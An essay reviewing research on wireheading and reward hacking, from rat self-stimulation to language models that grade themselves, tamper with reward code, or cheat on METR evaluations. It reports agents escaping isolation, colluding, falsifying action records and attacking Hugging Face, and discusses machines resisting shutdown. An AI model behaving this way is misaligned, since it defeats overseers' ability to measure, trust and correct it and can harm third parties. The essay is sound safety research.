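Operators can reduce the machine's reason to fight by leaving it alone. If the chance of their switching it off were 1 in 100,000 per step instead of 1 in 100, sitting idle for 1,000 steps would be worth about 995. An attack would be worthwhile only if the machine were more than 99.6 percent sure of success. Redwood Research makes a similar case in an essay on satisfying a model's desires when they are easy to satisfy. The essay compares a model that wants reward to a hungry dog, which works hard for a trainer who controls all the food. But if the trainer can't see the dog, or if there is spilled food nearby, hunger makes it less helpful. Wanting reward could likewise make a model less helpful when people ask it to do research they can't check.

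### When the machine damages itself

A machine could avoid this fighting by editing its own expectations so that it felt certain of survival. But its present expectations give it no reason to make that edit, so it would do so only if it didn't understand the edit or cared more about feeling safe than about future reward.

One participant in the safety-valve discussion imagined a machine whose training had left it with the goal of maximizing the current in one wire, because current in that wire had always accompanied reward. If the machine gained access to its own hardware before it understood what it was, or if it planned only a short way ahead, it might send a huge current through itself and burn out. If it planned for the long term, it would take over the universe, store all the energy it could find, and feed it gradually through the wire. Even a machine that burned out might first have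 written a program to maximize the current in the same wire. That program would retrieve the charred circuit boards from the rubbish and devote everything it could reach to powering them.

The participant thought the harmless outcome was unlikely, and compared relying on it to aiming a rocket at Mars and accidentally hitting the Moon. The possibility of that outcome might make disaster 90 percent likely instead of 99.9 percent, though these figures are intuitions rather than estimates. Still, the example shows that harmlessness depends on the order in which the machine gains its abilities.

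Kottke's version of the theorem has the machine rewrite its goal. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) considers the worry that an agent might adopt a trivial goal and then try only to survive. Whether it would try to survive depends on which trivial goal it adopts. A machine that scores only while it is running has a reason to stay on. It has no such reason if the new goal gives every future the same score, including those in which the machine is off, because no plan is then better than any other.

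### What the developers do next

Even a machine that let people switch it off might not be reassuring for long. Dai expected its builders to switch it off and try another design, which would probably still be unsafe. If, for example, each attempt has a one in ten chance of producing a dangerous machine and otherwise produces an idle one, then after ten independent attempts there is a 65 percent chance that somebody has built at least one dangerous machine.

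The attempts wouldn't be independent, because builders learn from each failure. But what they learn from an idle machine is mainly which shortcut to block. If they catch a machine faking its results, they may also start judging machines by results that are harder to fake, such as whether their work still holds up months later. That would give later machines a reason to plan further ahead. Another participant in the discussion expected builders to keep adding obstacles until the machine killed its builder in order to wirehead, "hopefully without killing everyone else in the process".

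A commenter on *The Lebowski Theorem* had seen the same reasoning in debates about why we see no alien civilizations, where one proposed explanation is that they all end up wireheading. The commenter doubted this because any individuals who didn't wirehead would survive and spread. Something similar should happen with commercial AI, since people will stop running machines that sit idle and keep the ones that work.

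A machine that wants reward could also do useful work, as long as it can't reach the reward itself. In *Reward button alignment*, Byrnes imagines an owner who asks such a machine to make a billion dollars. The owner hires lawyers and accountants to check the result, then waits an extra year before pressing the button in case the police or the public discover hidden harm. Byrnes thinks people could automate the economy and make trillions of dollars this way, until a catastrophic AI takeover. The arrangement works only if the machine cares about a reward at least a year away, but a machine that looks that far ahead also has a reason to seize the button and guard it.

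## How much depends on the shortcut being cheap

According to the original lotus comment, the failure happens because the shortcut takes little effort. Changing the effort required in the blue-panel example shows how much of the failure this explains. All the calculations about the painting robot below use invented numbers for illustration.

Suppose holding up the blue screen takes effort worth 70 points instead of 1. The robot that is scored on its camera image now nets 100 − 70 = 30 points from the screen and 40 from painting, so it paints. The owner gets 100 blue panels, even though the robot's score doesn't count panels. If the effort drops to 59 points, the screen nets 41, and the robot holds it up instead of painting.

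The robot scored on the panels never prefers the screen. Even if using the screen deducted no points, the robot would score no more than it would by doing nothing, and 40 points less than it would by painting.

The effort a shortcut takes also protects the owner less if the robot can reuse the shortcut. Suppose there is a second set of 100 panels, and one screen, which takes 70 points of effort to build, works for both. Painting both sets nets 80 points, while the screen nets 200 − 70 = 130. Flaws in scoring programs are often like this, because finding one takes effort but using it again takes almost none.

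### A robot that cares about both

An agent might care partly about the panels and partly about the image. Give the panels a weight of w, between 0 and 1, and the camera image the remaining 1 − w:

score = w × (blue panels) + (1 − w) × (blue panels in the image) − effort

With the original costs, the two plans are worth

paint: 100w + 100(1 − w) − 60 = 40

hold up the screen: 0 + 100(1 − w) − 1 = 99 − 100w

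The robot prefers the screen when 99 − 100w is greater than 40, that is, when w is below 0.59. A robot that gives the panels a weight of 0.55 puts more weight on them than on the image, but it still holds up the screen because doing so scores 44 points and the alternative scores 40.

If painting subtracts h points and the screen subtracts s, the same steps give a threshold of (h − s)/100, as long as painting is worth doing at all. The table keeps s at 1 point and increases h.

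| Effort to paint all 100 panels | Net score from painting | The robot prefers the screen if w is below |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 0.19 |
| 60 | 40 | 0.59 |
| 90 | 10 | 0.89 |
| 120 | −20 | 0.99 |

In the last row, painting is worse than doing nothing, so the screen only has to beat a score of 0.

A robot with a weight of 0.7 paints when the job costs 60 and cheats when it costs 90, even though its values are the same in both cases. An owner who tested it only on easy jobs might wrongly expect it to paint on hard ones too.

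The robot could also cheat on part of a job. Suppose half the panels are easy and half are hard. The robot loses 0.2 points for each easy panel it paints and 1 point for each hard one, which still makes 60 for the whole job. A robot with a weight of 0.5 can prop up the screen and work behind it, where each panel it paints adds 0.5 points. It paints the easy panels and leaves the hard ones bare, for a score of 25 + 50 − 10 − 1 = 64. This is probably harder to catch than a wall of bare panels, since an owner who checks a few may happen to pick painted ones.

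### Finding the shortcut and drifting towards it

These robots know what each option requires before they choose. A learner that works by trial and error must first find the screen by chance. Each rewarded use then makes the next one more likely, so the learner drifts from the intended task towards the shortcut, though this drift can start very slowly.

Suppose the robot has a 1 in 1,000 chance of trying the screen on its first attempt at a job. Each use of the screen multiplies the odds of using it again by 1.5, and painting leaves the odds unchanged.

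| Times the robot has used the screen | Chance of using it on the next attempt | Average wait for the next use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 1,000 attempts |
| 5 | 0.75% | 133 attempts |
| 10 | 5.5% | 18 attempts |
| 15 | 30% | 3 attempts |
| 18 | 60% | 2 attempts |

On average, the robot needs about 3,000 attempts to use the shortcut 18 times. The first use takes 1,000 of those attempts, while the last nine together take only about 85. Someone watching would see the robot rarely use the shortcut for a very long time, then rapidly start using it often.

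Whether the drift starts depends heavily on exploration, which is how often the learner tries something other than its usual behaviour. Because painting also earns reward, the robot may become less likely to try anything else. If each attempt at painting lowers the odds of trying the screen by 0.1 percent, the robot has about a 37 percent chance of never trying it. If the designers make it act at random at a fixed rate, it will eventually find the screen. They have a good reason to do so, because the robot also needs to experiment to discover better ways to paint, such as using a spray gun.

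Hiding the shortcut mostly delays its use. If the robot's chance of finding the screen falls from 1 in 1,000 per attempt to 1 in 100,000, the average wait for the first use is 100 times longer. That may be enough if training stops after 10,000 attempts, since the robot has only about a 10 percent chance of finding the screen by then.

Making the shortcut take more effort may not change what a learner does. If the training score depends only on whether the camera detected 100 blue panels, it doesn't subtract effort, so a screen that takes 70 units of effort earns the same reward as one that takes 1. The extra effort matters only if it makes the shortcut fail more often or take longer than the robot has.

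Harder tasks also make the drift more likely. Suppose again that the robot happens to use the screen in one attempt in 1,000. If the job is easy and one attempt in 10 succeeds, the robot earns about 100 rewards from doing the job for each one from the screen. If only one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, the screen is ten times as likely as the job to produce the first reward, and the robot may never learn that doing the job earns one too.

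An agent that understands cameras can work out what a screen would do without discovering it by accident. Greater ability should therefore make shortcuts easier to find. But it also makes the intended task easier, and a robot that could paint the whole set for 5 points would have little to gain from a screen. People tend to give more capable machines harder jobs, though, so I doubt the gap in effort between the task and the shortcut will close by itself.

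### The cheapest route that nobody has forbidden

An owner might forbid the robot to touch or block its camera, but the commenter whose paperclip maximizer stopped work in an infinite universe thought such bans would not be enough. An AI forbidden to wirehead or manipulate its perceptions would take the shortest route still open to it. The owner could ban that route too, and then the next, but would never know whether the bans covered every route.

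Suppose the robot could shine a blue floodlight on the bare panels for 5 points of effort, or wash them with coloured water that runs off in the rain for 25. Neither plan touches the camera. Once the screen is forbidden, the robot that is scored on its camera image uses the floodlight and nets 95. If the owner forbids the floodlight too, it uses the coloured water and nets 75. It goes back to paint only when the owner has thought of and forbidden every trick that takes less than 60 points of effort.

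The objection about doublethink applies here if the rule forbids all tampering and the robot understands that using the floodlight is tampering. But if the rule only forbids blocking the lens, the robot can follow it and still cheat with the floodlight, understanding exactly what it is doing.

The outcome is harder to predict when the rule forbids "tampering" and the robot has to decide what counts. Even a robot whose goal is about the panels could have trouble deciding. If some of its designers' photographs of blue panels showed white panels under blue light, it might conclude that the floodlight makes panels blue and that the job is done.

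The commenter who doubted such bans added that banning every shortcut would lose the most interesting part of an AI's creativity, its ability to find new solutions. A spray gun that paints all 100 panels for 20 points is a shortcut that nobody planned, and the owner would be delighted with it. A rule therefore can't identify bad shortcuts by how few points they take.

The same commenter thought that even if an AI as a whole did not cheat, its parts might, each making itself look more useful than it was, as departments in a bureaucracy do. Eurisko's rule that received credit for other rules' successes is a small example. Banning the agent as a whole from tampering could fail to prevent this, because the parts would be deceiving the agent.

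### Rats that stimulated their own brains

*Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (Olds and Milner, 1954) described the rat experiments behind the idea of wireheading. Thompson's biographical memoir *James Olds* (1999) reprints Olds's account of the discovery. Olds was aiming an electrode at a rat's midbrain and missed. He gave the rat a mild shock to the brain whenever it went to one corner of a large box, and it kept going back there. He and his colleagues could then steer it to almost any spot in the box by rewarding each step in the right direction with a shock.

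In a later test, the rat went 24 hours without food and was then put in a T-shaped maze with mash at the end of both arms. Halfway down the right arm, it received electrical brain stimulation. The rat learned to go to that point and always stopped there without going on to the food. The stimulation was closer than the mash, so it took less effort to reach. But the rat could apparently have had both by walking on, so saving effort doesn't explain why it stopped.

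The researchers next gave a rat a lever that switched on the current. The rat learned to use it in two to five minutes, and then stimulated itself about once every five seconds. When the experimenter turned off the current after half an hour, the rat pressed the lever about seven times and went to sleep.

Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, explained why the rats found the shortcut so quickly. The pedal was in front of the only opening in the box, so a rat looking out would step on it. Even when the pedal produced no current, rats stepped on it about 25 times in the first hour. When the current was on and the electrode was in one of the best places, a rat stopped wandering after two or three presses and then pressed once or twice a second.

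The rat experiment is good evidence that a learner can change its behaviour very fast once it has found a strong reward. We can learn little from it about whether a machine would find one, because the researchers installed the wire and put the pedal where the rat could hardly miss it. The rat also fell asleep when the current stopped, so we can't infer from its behaviour whether a machine that understood its reward channel would try to secure it.

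How long a rat kept pressing a pedal to stimulate its own brain seemed to depend on where the electrode was. One rat with an electrode in the hypothalamus pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and started again at the same rate. But rats with electrodes in the telencephalon, farther forward in the brain, seemed to become satisfied. One pressed 1,000 times an hour in daily one-hour sessions, but only 1,000 times in total when it had the pedal for 24 hours.

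### Choosing between current and food

In later experiments, rats given a direct choice between the current and food did not always choose the current. Shizgal's review chapter on brain stimulation, *On the neural computation of utility*, describes rats that gave up their only meal of the day to keep stimulating themselves. In his own experiments with Kent Conover, which the chapter also describes, rats chose between current and sugar solution. They chose only the current when it was strong enough, but they took the sugar when the current was weaker, even if they would work quite hard for that same current when there was no sugar.

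The rats behaved as if they were comparing two payoffs on a single scale and taking the larger. This makes them more like the robot that cares about both panels and images than like either of the simpler robots. Shizgal's explanation is that the current reaches the part of the brain that registers how valuable something is, but not the parts that identify what it is. For example, making rats short of salt led them to value a salty drink much more, but didn't observably change how much they valued the current. The electrode is much closer to reward tampering than to a screen in front of a camera, because the hungry rat in the maze didn't think it had eaten.

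Rossi and Stutz, in *The self-deprivation phenomenon*, gave hungry rats a choice between stimulation and food, and thirsty rats a choice between stimulation and water. The rats that preferred stimulation to food also preferred it to water. Free stimulation did not substantially reduce how much they ate or drank, so it doesn't seem to have satisfied their hunger or thirst. Rossi and Stutz suggest that the rats chose stimulation because it was a stronger reward.

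In one experiment, however, hungry rats either clearly preferred sugar pellets to electrical brain stimulation or showed no preference. McMurray, Conway and Roitman (2017), in *Brain Stimulation Reward Supports More Consistent and Accurate Rodent Decision-Making*, gave five rats one lever for stimulation and another for sugar. Each of the 20 sessions included up to 100 free choices, and the researchers tested five stimulation frequencies against one or two pellets.

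Five rats is a small group, but the way the current was delivered makes the result less surprising. Each choice gave the rat half a second of current, followed by a five-second pause, whereas the rats that missed their meals could have intense stimulation continuously. Shizgal describes two other experiments in which thirsty rats chose current over water if they had just received current, and otherwise chose water. A rat's appetite for the current seems to depend partly on having had some very recently. A planning agent that compared the long-run value of its options would not depend on recent exposure in this way.

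### What the rats did when prices rose

In *Economic Substitutability of Electrical Brain Stimulation, Food, and Water*, Green and Rachlin gave rats two levers that delivered rewards, and varied the effort each reward took by changing the number of presses required. They measured how readily the rats switched to the lever that required fewer presses. The rats switched most readily when both levers gave brain stimulation, and least readily between food and water, which meet different needs. According to Shizgal, brain stimulation replaced food or water about as easily as it replaced brain stimulation from the other lever.

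Hursh and Natelson (1981) compared how rats' demand for electrical brain stimulation and for food changed as each required more work. Shizgal reports that demand for stimulation was highly elastic, meaning that rats took much less of it as the required work increased, while demand for food was highly inelastic. The experiment used a closed economy, where the animal can get the reward only by working for it in the test chamber.

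In a made-up example, a rat presses a lever 10 times for each reward and takes 100 rewards a day. If the requirement doubles to 20 presses, the rat might press 1,900 times a day for 95 food pellets, but only 600 times for 30 bursts of electrical brain stimulation.

This seems to conflict with an earlier test in which Olds made rats cross an electrified grid between two levers, each of which delivered up to three bursts of current to the brain. Well-fed rats tolerated far stronger shocks to their feet for the current than rats that hadn't eaten for 24 hours did for food. But the test measured the strongest shock a rat would accept at one moment, not how much its total consumption fell as the current became harder to get. A rat can want something intensely and still take less of it when each burst requires more effort.

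So the rat results support the lotus comment's claim about effort, since making the shortcut harder reduced how much the rats used it, but it would be risky to expect the same of a machine. A rat that presses less for current can spend the time eating, grooming or sleeping, all of which it has its own reasons to do. The robot scored on its camera image has no other interests to turn to when the shortcut gets harder, so it keeps using the screen until painting becomes the easier way to get the same picture.

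## What experiments and incidents show

Researchers have also tested whether artificial agents take shortcuts when given the chance. They know more about these agents than Olds knew about his rats, because they choose the reward themselves and can often tell whether training ever rewarded the agent for taking the shortcut. Knowing this helps them tell whether an agent wants reward or is repeating a habit that was rewarded in training.

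### Two small worlds

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes one of the simplest versions of lotus-eating. A simulated agent waters tomato plants by walking over them on a small grid. Every plant has a 3 percent chance of drying out at each step, and the agent's reward is the number of plants that look watered. If the agent steps onto the cell that holds a bucket, the bucket covers its head and all the plants look watered, although none has changed. The researchers also kept a score, hidden from the agent, for the plants that really were watered.

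The agent reaches the bucket after a short walk and then only has to stay where it is. If it waters the plants instead, it has to keep working because they keep drying out. With ten watered plants, for example, one would dry out about every three steps.

Leike and colleagues trained two standard learning algorithms for a million steps each. Both learned to collect a high reward by using the bucket to alter their observations, and did badly on the hidden score. This is sensor tampering, but training directly rewarded it. One algorithm began by moving entirely at random and reduced its random moves to 1 percent over 900,000 steps, so it had many chances to find the bucket by accident. The agents also had no way to tell that using the bucket was cheating. Leike and colleagues ask how an agent could distinguish it from an ingenious solution, such as a sprinkler that waters every plant at once.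 The result is good evidence that training reinforced a habit, but it reveals almost nothing about the agents' goals.

The planner in *AIXIjs* didn't need practice to tamper with its own inputs. This approximation of AIXI searches a grid for a cell that dispenses reward, looking six steps ahead. Another cell lets it change its sensors so that every later observation carries a reward of about 10^16. The agent searches normally until that cell comes within six steps, then goes straight to it. Afterwards it does nothing useful, since every action brings the same reward.

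The agent set off before it had received any of that reward, so it was acting on a prediction. It pursued reward itself, but only because its programmers had written a planner that maximizes reward. The demonstration shows Ring and Orseau's reasoning operating in a running program. It is a poor test of how much ordinary reward an agent would give up to make the trip, though, because the prize is so large. If an ordinary reward were 100, the trip would be worth making even with a one in ten trillion chance of success.

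### The noisy screen

Some agents get reward for being surprised. Engineers add this "curiosity" reward when the real one is too rare for an agent to find by chance. It measures how badly the agent predicted what it would see next:

curiosity reward = (predicted observation − actual observation)²

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, tested curious agents in a maze of nine rooms, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal in the farthest room. Agents without curiosity never found the goal, while curious agents usually learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television to the maze and gave the agents an action that changed the channel at random.

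A corridor stops surprising the agent after a few visits, but a television that switches to a random channel keeps surprising it. If the television has ten equally likely channels, even a perfect model can assign the next picture a probability of only 1/10. The surprise, measured as −log₂(1/10), is about 3.3 bits every time the agent changes the channel. Each change takes one step, and training rewards the agent for it.

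The television slowed learning drastically, though in long enough runs some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently. None of them tampered with anything, and the picture and the prediction error were both real, so this is reward hacking that exploits the difference between being surprised and learning something. *AIXIjs* shows the same difference, since agents that sought unpredictable observations got stuck on a source of noise, while a knowledge-seeking agent that valued what it learned kept exploring.

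Later researchers weakened the attraction without removing it. An earlier remedy rewarded surprise only about things the agent can affect. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) points out that this fails once the agent holds the television's remote control. *Latent World Models For Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2020), which calls the effect the "couch-potato" issue, describes a way to make random pictures look alike to the agent's model, so that they stop being surprising. But in *Beyond Surprise* (2023), the television was still the main attraction for both curious agents compared. The better one scored 0.9 on its task, only slightly above the 0.85 of an agent without curiosity.

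### A proof about agents that can fake their reward

Language models now often judge their own work during training. In Constitutional AI, for instance, a model criticizes its own answers, and the criticism helps produce training data. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) asked what happens when a model's own grade becomes its reward.

They start with a short proof. It separates the intended reward, which depends on the true state of the world, from the implemented reward, which depends only on an observation. A task action can change the observation only by changing the world, whereas a faking action changes the observation directly. Rewards run from 0 to 1, and the proof makes three assumptions:

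- Faking gives an expected reward of 1, whatever the state of the world.
- No task action gives an expected reward above r, and r is less than 1.
- The agent can always fake.

Let γ be the discount factor, a number from 0 up to but not including 1. A reward that arrives one step later counts γ times as much. Faking at every step is then worth

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ)

and no plan can do better, because every reward is already the maximum. Now suppose the agent does one honest step and then follows the best possible plan. That is worth at most

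r + γ/(1 − γ)

The first value exceeds the second by 1 − r, so faking beats any task action by at least 1 minus the best honest reward, however patient the agent is. If γ is 0.9 and r is 0.8, an agent that always fakes gets a total value of 10. A single honest step reduces that to at most 9.8, and always being honest yields at most 8.

The algebra is correct, but the result depends mostly on the assumptions. Ring and Orseau's agent had to become confident that a delusion box existed, while the agent in this proof can fake from the start and never fails. Faking also carries no penalty. If it reduced reward by c at every step, it would beat steady honest work only when 1 − c was greater than r. With r at 0.8, any penalty above 0.2 would make honest work the better plan. The proof doesn't apply to a task the agent can do perfectly, since r would then be 1. It also identifies the best plan without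 showing that a learning algorithm will find it.

A model that grades itself fits the assumptions unusually well. It writes an answer and then a grade between 0 and 1, which is used as the reward. Writing "1" is as easy as writing "0.4" and earns the maximum reward even if the answer is nonsense.

### What happened when models graded themselves

Africa and Ting trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, under three conditions.

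| Condition | Does the model grade itself? | What sets the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | An external score |
| Honest | Yes | An external score |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade |

The models classified film reviews as positive or negative, did single-digit arithmetic, and summarized news articles in one sentence. The external score for summaries was ROUGE, which measures how much of the wording matches a reference summary. Each run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples, so each example appeared five times.

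On summarization, Llama's reward in the Selfgrade condition rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. In the Control condition, both were about 0.20. Africa and Ting also measured grade inflation, the average grade a model gives itself minus its average accuracy. For summaries, it was about 0.92 when the grades set the reward and 0.55 when they had no effect.

So inflation equal to about 60 percent of the Selfgrade figure appeared without any reward for it. Africa and Ting call this baseline overconfidence. Some of it may come from the measure, because ROUGE gives a low score to a good summary that uses different words from the reference. A model that gives such a summary 0.7 isn't necessarily overrating it. Subtracting the baseline leaves 0.37, which is the better estimate of how much inflation the link to reward added.

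The effect was much smaller where right answers were clear. Inflation on film reviews was about 0.20 in the Selfgrade condition. In the Honest condition, it was near zero or negative for both reviews and arithmetic. The proof gives a reason to expect this pattern. If the best honest reward for a summary is about 0.2, faking gains 0.8, but faking gains almost nothing for a model that already gets nearly all its sums right.

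Africa and Ting suggest that an ambiguous task makes a model expect less from honest work, so a guaranteed reward looks more attractive. The training method offers a simpler explanation that doesn't require the model to expect anything. After each round, the algorithm compares the reward with a running average and makes the model more or less likely to produce that answer and that grade. The quality of the answer matters only as far as it affects the grade. Suppose the average is 0.6. If the model writes a poor summary and gives it 0.9, training makes that summary and that grade more likely. If it writes a good summary and gives it 0.4, training makes both less likely.

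Another reason to think this was habit is that the Honest and Selfgrade conditions used the same prompt, so the instructions couldn't show whether a model's grade counted. The difference between the conditions must therefore have come from the training updates, not from a model reading the rules and deciding to cheat.

Training might still have given the models the goal of getting high grades or reward. Africa and Ting didn't test this by changing what earned reward and seeing whether the models adapted at once, so their result is compatible with Turner's view but doesn't confirm it.

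Llama mostly abandoned its tasks in the Selfgrade condition, but Mistral kept an arithmetic accuracy of 0.75 while inflating its grades. Africa and Ting suggest that capable models may treat good work and faking as two sources of reward that add together. That could happen early in training, while a model still gives right answers higher grades than wrong ones. Once every grade is close to 1, a right answer adds no reward. Perhaps Mistral could already add single digits, and training did not push it away from right answers. Knowing its accuracy before training would help settle this.

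Africa and Ting acknowledge that two small models and three tasks are a narrow basis for conclusions, and that writing a high number is a very simple form of tampering. A larger model might resist it, or tamper more subtly. They also warn that a model that understands its situation might inflate its grades even after the link between grades and reward is removed, because people use the grades to decide whether to trust or deploy it. Their experiment couldn't detect that.

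### Tricks that training did not reward

A 2024 Anthropic study, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, tested whether rewarding small deceptions would lead a model to a larger one. Carson Denison and colleagues trained a language model on a series of tasks it could game, from flattering a user's political views to altering a checklist so unfinished work looked complete. They then gave it access to the code that computed its reward, which no earlier task had involved.

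The model edited its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about one in 730. In 7 of those 45, it also changed the tests that might have revealed the edit. A comparison model trained only to be helpful never tampered in 100,000 trials. At the first model's rate, it would have tampered about 137 times, so chance can't plausibly explain the difference.

What the model learned in earlier training carried over to a new kind of tampering. But the edit was easy to make, and a model that wanted reward above all else should have made it far more often than once in 730 trials. The result fits a loose tendency to game tasks better than a settled desire for reward.

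Later work disagrees about how far such tendencies spread. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* cites a 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, who trained a model in real coding environments and found strong, consistent misalignment beyond the hacking itself. That study also trained the model on specially written documents. The essay reports a much narrower effect from reinforcement learning alone. Its model learned tricks suited to particular contexts and sometimes found new ones in unfamiliar environments, but generalized very little beyond trying to get success or reward "when it can do so fairly easily".

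It is hard to explain a new trick in a new setting as the repetition of an old behavior. The model may want to score well, or it may have learned to spot loopholes. It seems to have looked for shortcuts mainly when they were easy, which supports the original lotus comment.

### Cheating that upsets the measurement

By 2026, the most advanced models cheated often enough to interfere with measurements of their ability. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The test included more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

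METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy to score better. In its usual set-up, METR detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had tested. The estimate of Sol's ability depended heavily on how METR treated those attempts.

| Treatment of the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
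|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, the usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. The middle row is the most informative about the role of effort. Leaving out the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks, because METR had detected cheating in every otherwise usable attempt at them. Long tasks take the most effort to do honestly, so this is what we would expect if models turn to shortcuts when the intended job is hard. METR doesn't report how much effort the cheating itself took.

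METR's examples involve finding out about hidden tests or expected answers, which is mostly reward hacking without tampering. Sol received no training reward during the test. It may have been repeating behaviour that had been rewarded in training, or acting as though training were still going on, as Mallen predicts a reward-seeker would. Distinguishing these explanations would require a record of what Sol's training rewarded. METR also thinks that prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats.

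OpenAI reported similar behaviour in its system card, the document a developer publishes about a model's abilities and risks. R&D World quotes OpenAI as acknowledging there that Sol had cheated on tasks and made up research results. METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was so open, because that suggested OpenAI would notice something worse. METR would worry more if later models seemed much better behaved, since they might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

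### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must use a given software flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data. Some of the agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), for which three investigators examined about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning, reached a different conclusion from the obvious one, that the agents wanted to steal the answers.

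Many of the agents had tasks that were unintentionally impossible. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated found a way to exchange messages, and within hours they had worked out how to find the correct answer to any task. They could have submitted those answers, but they believed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained them and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so submitting the answers would have worked.

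The agents spent the next few days on methods that took much more effort. They tried to interfere with the scorer, make the tasks easier, and falsify the records of their own actions. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, which METR thinks was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, says in a summary that this was the most common motive in the agents' written reasoning. Others were looking for solutions to particular tasks or for useful credentials. By July 13, the end of the period METR examined, they still had no general way to fool the scorer.

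This behavior looks much less like a fixed habit than anything in the tomato garden. The agents formed a theory of how they were scored, looked for evidence, and changed their plans when they learned something new. Cohen predicted something close to this for an agent that wants to know where its reward comes from. But the score here was a benchmark result, and METR's account doesn't show that the agents were pursuing a training reward.

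Some of their behaviour also fits badly with an agent that cares only about its own score. Several ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks because the results would help the others. Some of these volunteers risked little, since agents that had already seen an answer the wrong way expected to fail anyway, and recruiters looked for agents with little of their budget left. But Ajeya Cotra, another of the investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that agents often helped their peers even when it did nothing for their own tasks. They may have wanted the group to pass, or training may have made them cooperative. However, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, a LessWrong post about the report, quotes one agent that considered the attack malicious and stayed out of it.

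Nobody outside OpenAI can yet say how much of this came from training. METR's remit covered neither that question nor OpenAI's disclosure that agents had been using unapproved message boards during training since May. The investigators couldn't run experiments on the main model involved, which OpenAI describes as "highly-persistent". According to Greenblatt, Sol accounted for only about 5 percent of the activity.

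### Whether a lazy optimizer would work this hard

These agents worked for days, but they may still fit the lotus comment's description of a system that takes the easy way out. An agent can compare only the options it knows about, based on how much effort it thinks each would take and how likely it thinks each is to succeed. Many of these agents thought the honest task was impossible and the easy cheat worthless. Of the routes they thought might work, the one that took days may have been the easiest.

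They could also have given up but didn't, which suggests that effort counted very little in their choices. Suppose a pass is worth 1, giving up is worth 0, and days of research have a 2 percent chance of producing a pass. An agent that ignores effort will do the research, because 0.02 is more than 0. An agent that counts the effort as a loss of 0.03 will give up. Unless training or the score penalizes effort, an optimizer has no reason to avoid it. It will prefer an easier route when that makes success more likely or leaves time for something else, and otherwise it may put in almost any amount of effort.

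The agents' behaviour is consistent with Bach's Lebowski theorem, since for many of them the task was harder than any hack. But the theorem is comforting only if the hack stays small and private, and here it grew into an attack on another company.

The agents also had the right answers within hours, but they doubted that they had a perfect score and kept working. The machine in Dai's argument, by contrast, would be guarding a perfect score it already had. An agent that can't verify its success has a reason to keep working, so uncertainty about the scorer can turn an easy shortcut into a lot of work. The incident doesn't show what the agents would have done after a confirmed pass. Researchers could test this by giving similar agents a pass they can verify and plenty of unused budget in a properly isolated environment.

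## Designs meant to prevent it

Several researchers have tried to design agents that would leave their inputs alone even when they could easily alter them. Some proposals change what the agent maximizes. Others limit how hard it optimizes, give it more evidence, or change how people train and check it. Nearly all need people to supply something the agent can't corrupt, such as a correct rule for learning or a few readings known to be true, and this requirement is usually their weakest point.

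### Learning what the owner wants

In *Learning What to Value*, Dewey (2011) argued that in the real world, reinforcement learning can only define agents whose goal is to maximize expected reward. People have other goals, and he said extremely intelligent agents of this kind would often work against those goals. He proposed the value learner instead. Its designers give it many possible utility functions and a rule for judging from evidence which one is right.

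In rough notation, a value learner rates a plan by

sum over all h of P(h | plan) × [sum over all U of P(U | h) × U(h)]

Here h is a complete history of actions and observations, and U is one of the possible utility functions. P(U | h) is the probability the agent would assign to U after that history.

The LessWrong post *value learners and wireheading* explains this with a drone that has to deliver a sandwich but doesn't know whether its customer is at home or at work. Suppose delivering to the right address earns 1 point, delivering to the wrong one earns nothing, and finding out which is right subtracts 0.1. A drone that guesses can expect 0.5 points, while one that finds out first can expect 0.9 if it judges the delivery by what it will know by then. If it judged the delivery by its present beliefs, each address would still be worth 0.5, and finding out would only lower its expected score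 to 0.4. A value learner therefore has to judge each future by what it would believe about its goal in that future.

An agent that judges by its future goal may sound dangerous after the story of Gandhi and the pill, because it might steer itself towards an easy goal. According to the post, the design guards against this by making the update an abstract calculation that the agent can't physically interfere with. The designers fix the rule P(U | h) in advance. If the rule is well behaved, the agent can't deliberately make one utility function more likely, so the drone can plan to find out where the customer is but can't plan for the answer to be "at home".

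The designers still have to write the rule, which for the painting robot means specifying how likely each possible goal is after every possible series of camera images, including images of a blue screen. The post suggests asking whether an agent would expect to gain by pressing a magic button that rewrites human brains. It might, if people supply the evidence about the goal and the agent can influence what they say. The post's remedy is to have the agent predict people's answers with a model that leaves out the agent's influence on them. The post says this agent would not wirehead, but also calls the arrangement "a sort of weird doublethink".

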